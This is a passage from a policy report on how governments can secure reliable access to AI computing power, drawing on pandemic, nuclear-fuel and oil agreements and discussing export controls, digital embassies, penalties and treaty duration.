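The WHO's members tried to write better rules for the next pandemic by adopting a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Manufacturers that take part would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and sell the rest at affordable prices. The percentages apply to production as it happens, so poorer countries would not have to wait until richer customers had received their orders. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses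 of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, and a fifth of that would have been about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

In return, poorer countries mainly offer quick access to samples and genetic data of dangerous new pathogens. An annex is supposed to set out this exchange, and states cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex. They missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026.

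*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026), a report for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes rival proposals by African states and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold the pathogen samples and data and on when a company's obligations would begin. Another dispute is whether to agree on standard contracts with manufacturers now or to set only minimum requirements in the annex and let WHO negotiate each contract later. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025.

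Talks in September ended without consensus even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, although delegates thought their positions were getting closer (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After more talks in November, governments again said they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

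In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) doubts that access to pathogens gives poorer countries reliable leverage. A company can usually get the same virus or its genetic sequence from someone else, and proving which sample it used may be impossible. Love would instead tie the obligations to government approval of a product for sale.

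Both sides have some support in history. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of bird flu after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers have since promised roughly a tenth of their future production. Withholding worked because Indonesia had a large share of the known human cases. But in January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus within weeks of the first reported cases, after which no country had anything left to withhold.

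Approval for sale gives governments more leverage, but mainly those with large markets. During a shortage, a manufacturer that can sell every dose in Europe loses little if a small country refuses to approve its vaccine. AI companies short of chips would be in the same position. Love's proposal would therefore need some governments with large markets to impose the obligation on behalf of everyone else.

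### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Timing | What the other states could offer or withhold | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One state had the bomb | The Soviet Union could build its own | International ownership | No agreement |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Three states had tested bombs | Cold War loyalty | An international uranium bank | No working bank, but supply through separate deals |
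| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states had tested bombs | Giving up nuclear weapons | Peaceful technology | Reactors and fuel on sale, but little enrichment technology |
| Eurodif, 1975 | Four years before the plant opened | Iran's money | 10% of output | Money back, but no fuel |
| Fuel bank, 2010 | Fuel was plentiful | Less reason to build enrichment plants | Fuel as a last resort | Full since 2019, with no known use |
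| Oil concessions, 1970s | After companies had drilled | Oil in a tight market | More revenue and control | Both arrived |
| Oil sharing, 1974 | A year after the embargo | Members' own reserves and savings | Shared oil after a 7% loss | No compulsory sharing, but six joint releases |
| COVAX, 2020 | Before vaccines existed | Little except pooled money | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | Just over 900 million by then |
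| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | After the pandemic | Pathogen samples and data | Up to 20% of production | Not in force |

Signing early did not reliably secure supply. Iran and COVAX both signed before production began, but in both cases another government decided what happened to the goods. The oil producers did best by waiting, because the market had moved in their favour. The oil importers negotiated late, but they were agreeing how to divide oil that they would hold themselves.

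Possession explains more of these results than timing does. Oil producers had the wells, oil importers had full storage tanks, France had the Eurodif plant, and India had the vaccine factories. This gives a government some reason to prefer chips on its own soil, or held by an independent body, to a better-sounding claim on chips elsewhere.

These cases cannot prove a rule, however. Researchers and officials remember them because something dramatic happened, while steady supply leaves little record. Japan and South Korea, for example, have run reactors on fuel enriched abroad for decades. The nine agreements also differ in timing, leverage, scarcity and the nature of the goods, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one factor. Even a single case can support opposite advice. COVAX acted too late if the problem was that rich countries had ordered first, but too early if the problem was that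 it had to rely on factories that did not yet have a vaccine to make.

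## Whether a promise of access can be made to hold

Most countries will rely on promises from other countries for their compute, as countries without oil wells or vaccine factories had to for oil and vaccines. A government can negotiate terms that make a cut-off slower, less likely or more expensive for the supplier. Which terms are worth paying for depends on how access is likely to fail.

### How access fails

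Export rules can change within days. On 15 November 2026 Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the American-led statement on AI supply chains. The next day the US Commerce Department, citing the risk that chips would be diverted, filed a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most American companies are exempt, so Microsoft can bring chips into Singapore if the exporter reports the sale, while a Singaporean company needs a licence for the same chips. The licence may still be granted, but the requirement puts local owners at a disadvantage.

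The rule also affects data centres that are already running. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to independent data centres in other countries. Those that already rent more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future exports.

A supplier's government may also put its own needs first when compute is short. The nearest recent case came in April 2026, when Anthropic wanted to offer Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 70 more organisations. White House officials objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reason, according to a source cited in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, was that extra users might leave too little computing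 power for the US government. Officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors (also reported in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*), but the company replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The 70 organisations did not have access yet, so the case is weak evidence of how existing customers would fare.

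Companies sometimes withdraw service without a government order. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving firms more than half owned by companies based in China or other places where it does not sell, wherever those firms operated. A company may also go further than its government requires. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone, although the American order covered only foreigners, including the company's own foreign staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

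Access can also lose value gradually as chips age. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer ranked fourth in the world when it opened in November 2022. Its nearly 14,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020, are equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Germany's JUPITER opened less than three years later with almost five times as much computing power, so Leonardo's users fell behind even though they kept all the access they had been promised.

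Some governments worry more about deliberate pressure. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another country. It cites Elon Musk's power over Starlink's satellite coverage in Ukraine as a sign of what private companies could do. None of the AI cases above was openly an attempt to win a concession. But a supplier can apply pressure without cutting off access if the customer knows it could not go long without the supplier.

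### Chips at home, shares and spare sites

Chips on a member's own soil are the best protection against a sudden cut-off, but only if local staff can run them. A foreign operator still answers to its own government, and Richardson and colleagues found that domestic companies operated only 19% of the AI projects in their survey, measured by value. An agreement should therefore let a local operator take over if the foreign one stops work, and give it the passwords, spare parts and software it would need, although the chips would still age.

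A shareholding brings dividends, information and perhaps a vote, but no computing time. Iran, for example, held a stake in the Eurodif enrichment plant but received no enriched uranium from it. A shareholding is more useful as insurance against high prices, because the chip owner's profits will probably rise in a shortage and a member can use its gains to help pay the higher cost of renting chips. To secure the chips themselves, the member would need a separate lease on specific machines that stayed valid if the company changed owners.

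Spare capacity in several countries protects against war, power cuts and any one government's orders. Suppose a government needs 10,000 H100-equivalents for essential services and wants to survive the loss of any one site. It has to pay for 20,000 if it uses two equal sites, 15,000 if it uses three and 12,500 if it uses five. More sites therefore reduce the cost of the reserve, provided no single order can stop several of them. If Microsoft operated sites in Finland, Canada and Japan, an American order could stop all three.

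Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said after the June cut-off that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Complete independence from Washington would require chips made without American technology, and China has few to spare. Using operators from different countries is a more realistic aim.

### Digital embassies

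A country can also put machines or data abroad under an agreement that keeps the host's police and courts away from them. This arrangement is called a digital embassy. Estonia, which runs most of its government online, suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted copies of its records somewhere safe. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, whose text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). Luxembourg rents Estonia a secure space, and Estonia owns the equipment inside. The main terms are:

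- Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- No court or agency may search or seize the equipment or the data.
- If communications fail, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.
- Three arbitrators settle disputes, and their decision is final.
- Either country can end the agreement on 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg must hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative.

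Estonia wanted a treaty because ordinary diplomatic law might not cover servers. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask explains that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Estonia's site was designed to back up ten important datasets, including the land and population registers (e-Estonia, 2020). Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021 (Government of Luxembourg, *E-embassies in Luxembourg*).

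AI computing is harder to protect this way than stored data, because Estonia can keep another copy of its land register elsewhere but cannot copy computing power. A site with 10,000 modern chips would need about 10 megawatts for the chips alone, so a host could stop it by withholding electricity, without entering the building. The Estonian treaty gives the site priority for communications but has no similar clause for electricity. It also binds only Luxembourg, so it could not oblige an American company to supply new chips.

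The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) extends the idea from stored data to AI work. Its framework covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operation. Its recommendations include encryption with no keys held by an intermediary, independent audits, and practice moving work to another site. It also suggests temporary protections to keep guests from being displaced when the host's demand surges. These protections would be the most valuable term in a shortage, but the framework leaves the amount and duration for governments to negotiate.

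Gulf states are preparing laws for larger sites. Bahrain lets approved cloud centres operate under a foreign customer's law. A Saudi draft law would allow sites reserved for one foreign government and shared sites where each country's work ran under its own law. If the chips were American, the host, the foreign customer's government and the United States could all have a claim over the same machine. In *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, Li and Mueller (2026) therefore urge governments to settle in advance which law applies when rules conflict or a host invokes emergency powers.

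Reciprocal hosting may be a stronger safeguard than legal immunity, because if each country holds something the other needs, each has a reason to keep the agreement. France and the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2025 to plan data embassies in both countries.

### Notice, priority and penalties

A notice period gives a customer time to move. Going by average construction times, the 24 months in the Estonian treaty would be enough to build a replacement data centre in the United States or the Emirates, but not in Britain, South Korea or Germany. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. In four months a country could probably move its software to capacity it had already reserved, but it would struggle to build new capacity.

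No government will promise months of notice before cutting off access to a model it thinks is dangerous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials acted in June after another company claimed it could get around a model's safeguards. A realistic clause would allow the immediate suspension of a named model, require a hearing with partner governments within two weeks, and oblige the supplier to keep an older model running. The 18-day cut-off in June would still have happened under this clause, but the partners would have had a hearing before it ended.

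Partners could also ask for an exemption, such as the one for "trusted partners" that G7 leaders discussed that month, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). But Anthropic could not apply the ban selectively on a shared cloud service, as The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* explains. An exemption would work only if the company could already identify the exempt users, so partner governments would need separate, verified accounts before a crisis.

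Priority rules determine who gets the remaining computing power in a shortage. Suppose a shared pool of 200,000 H100-equivalents loses 80,000 of them. With equal cuts, every user keeps 60% of its computing time. If hospitals, power grids and other essential services need 50,000 and have priority, they keep all their computing time and the other users keep 47%. Every member would be tempted to call its own work essential, so the agreement should limit work classed as essential to perhaps a quarter of each member's allocation. A priority rule doesn't add capacity, and it can't help a member that an export order has excluded.

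Prepayment gives the supplier a reason to build and the member a firm claim, but it puts the member's money at risk. At $3 an hour each, 10,000 H100s cost $788 million for three years. If the supplier stopped after one year, it would be holding about $525 million for undelivered service. The member could avoid this by paying into an independent account that released the money to the supplier in monthly installments.

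Arbitration takes longer than cutting off access. Under the Estonian treaty, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint missing arbitrators, but only after three months. A compute agreement could name a standing arbitrator with power to order temporary measures within days. An American company would still have to obey the US government over the arbitrator, so arbitration is more useful in commercial disputes than in political ones.

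A local court can sometimes act faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days of Nayara suing in Delhi. India is a large market for Microsoft, and a court in a small country might have had less effect.

Penalties for breaking a promise of access have to rise with the market price. If a supplier has promised computing time at $3 an hour and can resell it for $6, it gains $3 an hour by breaking the contract and refunding the customer. A fixed penalty of $1 an hour would deter it only until the market price passed $4. The supplier should instead pay whatever a replacement costs, though this is little help to the customer if nobody else is selling computing time.

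Contracts also commonly excuse a company that cannot deliver because of a government order. A treaty could make the government that issued the order responsible for the loss. Governments may resist paying damages, so partners could reserve the right to suspend benefits they offer, such as tax breaks or fast approval for new data centres.

### A fixed number, a fixed share or a level of service

All of these terms protect a promised amount, and how an agreement defines that amount determines who bears the burden as the world's stock of computing power grows. A pool of 200,000 H100-equivalents would be 1% of a world stock of 20 million, roughly the total that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 50 million after one year and 125 million after two, and a pool that stayed the same size would fall to 0.4% and then 0.16% of it.

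A supplier that promises a fixed quantity knows exactly what it owes, but the members fall behind as the world stock grows. Keeping them at a fixed share would require someone to finance another 300,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 750,000 in the second. At $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, renting the original pool would cost $5.3 billion a year, and renting 1% of the world stock two years later would cost $33 billion a year. If rental prices fell as fast as computing hardware has become cheaper, the later bill would still be about $19 billion. A supplier is unlikely to absorb that increase, so members would probably have to pay in proportion to their use, as Intelsat's members did.

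A guaranteed level of service defines what users can do, and the supplier decides how many chips that takes. By the earlier estimate for Amazon's Ergo model, 200,000 H100s could serve about 3.6 million people or AI agents at once. An agreement could guarantee service for that many, using a model no more than six months behind the best. If better models needed twice as much computation for each answer every year, the supplier would have to provide 800,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the second year. If more efficient software halved the computation each year, 50,000 would be enough by then.

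| Promise | H100-equivalents after two years | Share of world stock | Who bears the cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | 200,000 | 0.16% | Members, who fall behind or buy more |
| Fixed 1% share | 1,250,000 | 1% | Whoever finances the expansion |
| Level of service, if each answer needs twice as much computation every year | 800,000 | 0.64% | The supplier |
| Level of service, if each answer needs half as much every year | 50,000 | 0.04% | The supplier, which keeps the savings |

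A ministry that mainly wants reliable services should probably choose a level of service, which keeps its value when chips change. Researchers who want to train models need the chips themselves. A percentage share is most valuable to a government worried about its position relative to other countries, but it is also the easiest to dispute. For example, 1% would have been 120,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, rather than 200,000, if only chips already operating at the end of 2025 were counted.

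A mixed promise could limit both sides' risks. For example, members might receive 200,000 H100-equivalents or 0.5% of the world stock, whichever was larger. They would have 625,000 after two years if growth continued, and would still have 200,000 if investment in AI collapsed.

### How long the terms should last

None of these formulas will suit every future, and governments know this when they sign treaties. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studies how they deal with it in *The Continent of International Law* (2020). More than 80% of the economic agreements in her random sample from the UN's treaty collection had an end date. The average agreement in the sample let members withdraw but not temporarily suspend an obligation. About half had rules for settling disputes.

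Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that an end date can make a treaty promise more believable, because each state needs to find the terms worth keeping for only a few years. Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. Members changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

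Uncertainty about who will gain makes short-term agreements more attractive. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides its benefits, then renegotiate. This works less well when outside events obscure the agreement's effects. If an earthquake in Taiwan caused a chip shortage, for instance, members of a compute pool could not easily tell whether their allocation rule had failed or they had been unlucky. Renegotiation also takes time and money, and *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) finds that states use end dates less when renegotiating is more burdensome.

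*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that how long a treaty lasts depends on existing laws and institutions as well as on uncertainty. EU members, for example, already have courts and budgets through which they could adjust a long agreement, while a new group of middle powers would have to write procedures for adjusting it into the treaty.

A review helps whichever side has gained strength since signing. African coffee growers benefited because their production was rising, but a country whose share of compute is falling might get worse terms at each review. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make it hard to leave. The United States therefore has reason to prefer short-term agreements, and weaker partners have reason to ask for a minimum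 that later reviews cannot reduce.

The rule for what happens if talks fail may matter more than the review date. Intelsat's old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. If a compute agreement expired instead, the supplier could wait for the deadline, when partners who needed the service would be under pressure to accept its terms.

Omitting an exit clause is also risky. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, members of a treaty without one generally have no right to withdraw. A change in circumstances is grounds for leaving only if the members did not foresee it and it radically transforms their obligations. A government that wanted to leave in 2029 because chips had become faster would struggle to show that it had not foreseen this.

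### Reviews triggered by events

An agreement can also require talks when a measurable threshold is reached, such as a set level of ownership concentration. The five hyperscalers' share was 71% at the end of 2025 and had been rising by about four percentage points a year. If that continued, a threshold of 75% would be reached around the end of 2026, perhaps before the treaty took effect, and one of 80% in early 2028. But ownership is an imperfect measure of bargaining power, so reaching the threshold should start talks and leave the allocation unchanged until they finish.

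A shortage calls for faster action. Oil shortages raised prices but never triggered the importers' compulsory sharing, so a compute agreement could use the rental price of a standard chip as its trigger. In early 2026 that price rose fast enough to cross a threshold of a 25% increase within six months. Members would need an independent price index, because large cloud companies set their own list prices. They would also need to measure waiting times, in case suppliers rationed chips without charging more.

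A cut-off is the easiest event to verify. If a member lost service for more than seven days, for example, the agreement could require the others to lend it a set amount of capacity unless they voted not to. This would protect a member that one supplier had singled out, but it would fail if the same order had cut off all the members.

### What a deal could settle now

In late 2026, governments know enough to agree on procedures and a first delivery, but they know much less about which chips or models they will need in 2030. Chips stay useful for frontier training for about four years, so an agreement of four or five years, with a review after two, would be a reasonable starting point.

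| Subject | Settle now | Leave for review |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A first delivery within a year and a permanent minimum | The share or level of service in later years |
| Hardware | A standard test of useful speed and a maximum age | The type of chip |
| Shortages | The order of priority and a limit on essential work | Which services count as essential |
| Cut-offs | Notice, emergency hearings and access to older models | Which new models need special controls |
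| Breach | Payment of the full cost of a replacement | The sum, which follows the market price |
| Expiry | Service continues during renegotiation | The next set of terms |

Flexible terms can make an agreement easier to sign, but too many would leave little to enforce. The first delivery matters most because it's the only benefit members are sure to receive before a dispute. Suppliers would probably resist the permanent minimum and the rule that service continues during talks if the agreement expires, since both weaken their position at the first review. A country that could win only one should usually choose continued service, because a minimum is worth little once the agreement that contains it has lapsed.

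### Whether any clause binds a dominant supplier

Sceptics think a supplier as strong as the United States will break any of these promises in a serious crisis. No international court can make Washington ship chips, and American companies have to obey American law. Finke similarly assumes that if members of a treaty limiting AI cannot shut down one another's data centres, little except damage to its reputation stops a great power from breaking the agreement. India set a precedent when it stopped vaccine shipments to COVAX despite a valid contract.

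Supporters reply that a written promise makes a breach more damaging to the government that commits it, even if it can't prevent one. The June order upset American allies although it broke no treaty on access. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift it within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school warns in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) that using such control may strengthen the United States in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less.

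It is unclear how much these costs influenced Washington. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to new security commitments. The experts' letter may therefore have made no difference. Approved organisations had begun to regain access to Mythos 5 the week before, according to Axios, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. Five months later, the Commerce Department imposed its new licensing rule on Singapore and four other countries.

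Allies are also slow to stop using American technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a package of EU proposals meant to reduce dependence on it. But Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the package's strong standard for European control. An American official could reasonably conclude that most European customers would stay.

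Clauses are most likely to change decisions when the supplier has only a moderate reason to break its word. Suppose its gain from a cut-off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it would lose 40 in trust and business. It would cut off access in 60% of disputes. If penalties and partners' right to retaliate raised the loss to 60, it would do so in 40%. The clauses would prevent a third of the cut-offs, all in disputes where the supplier stood to gain between 40 and 60. They would not prevent a cut-off in a war, or when a government believed that a model could cause a catastrophe. For those cases, a country would need working chips and models under its own control.
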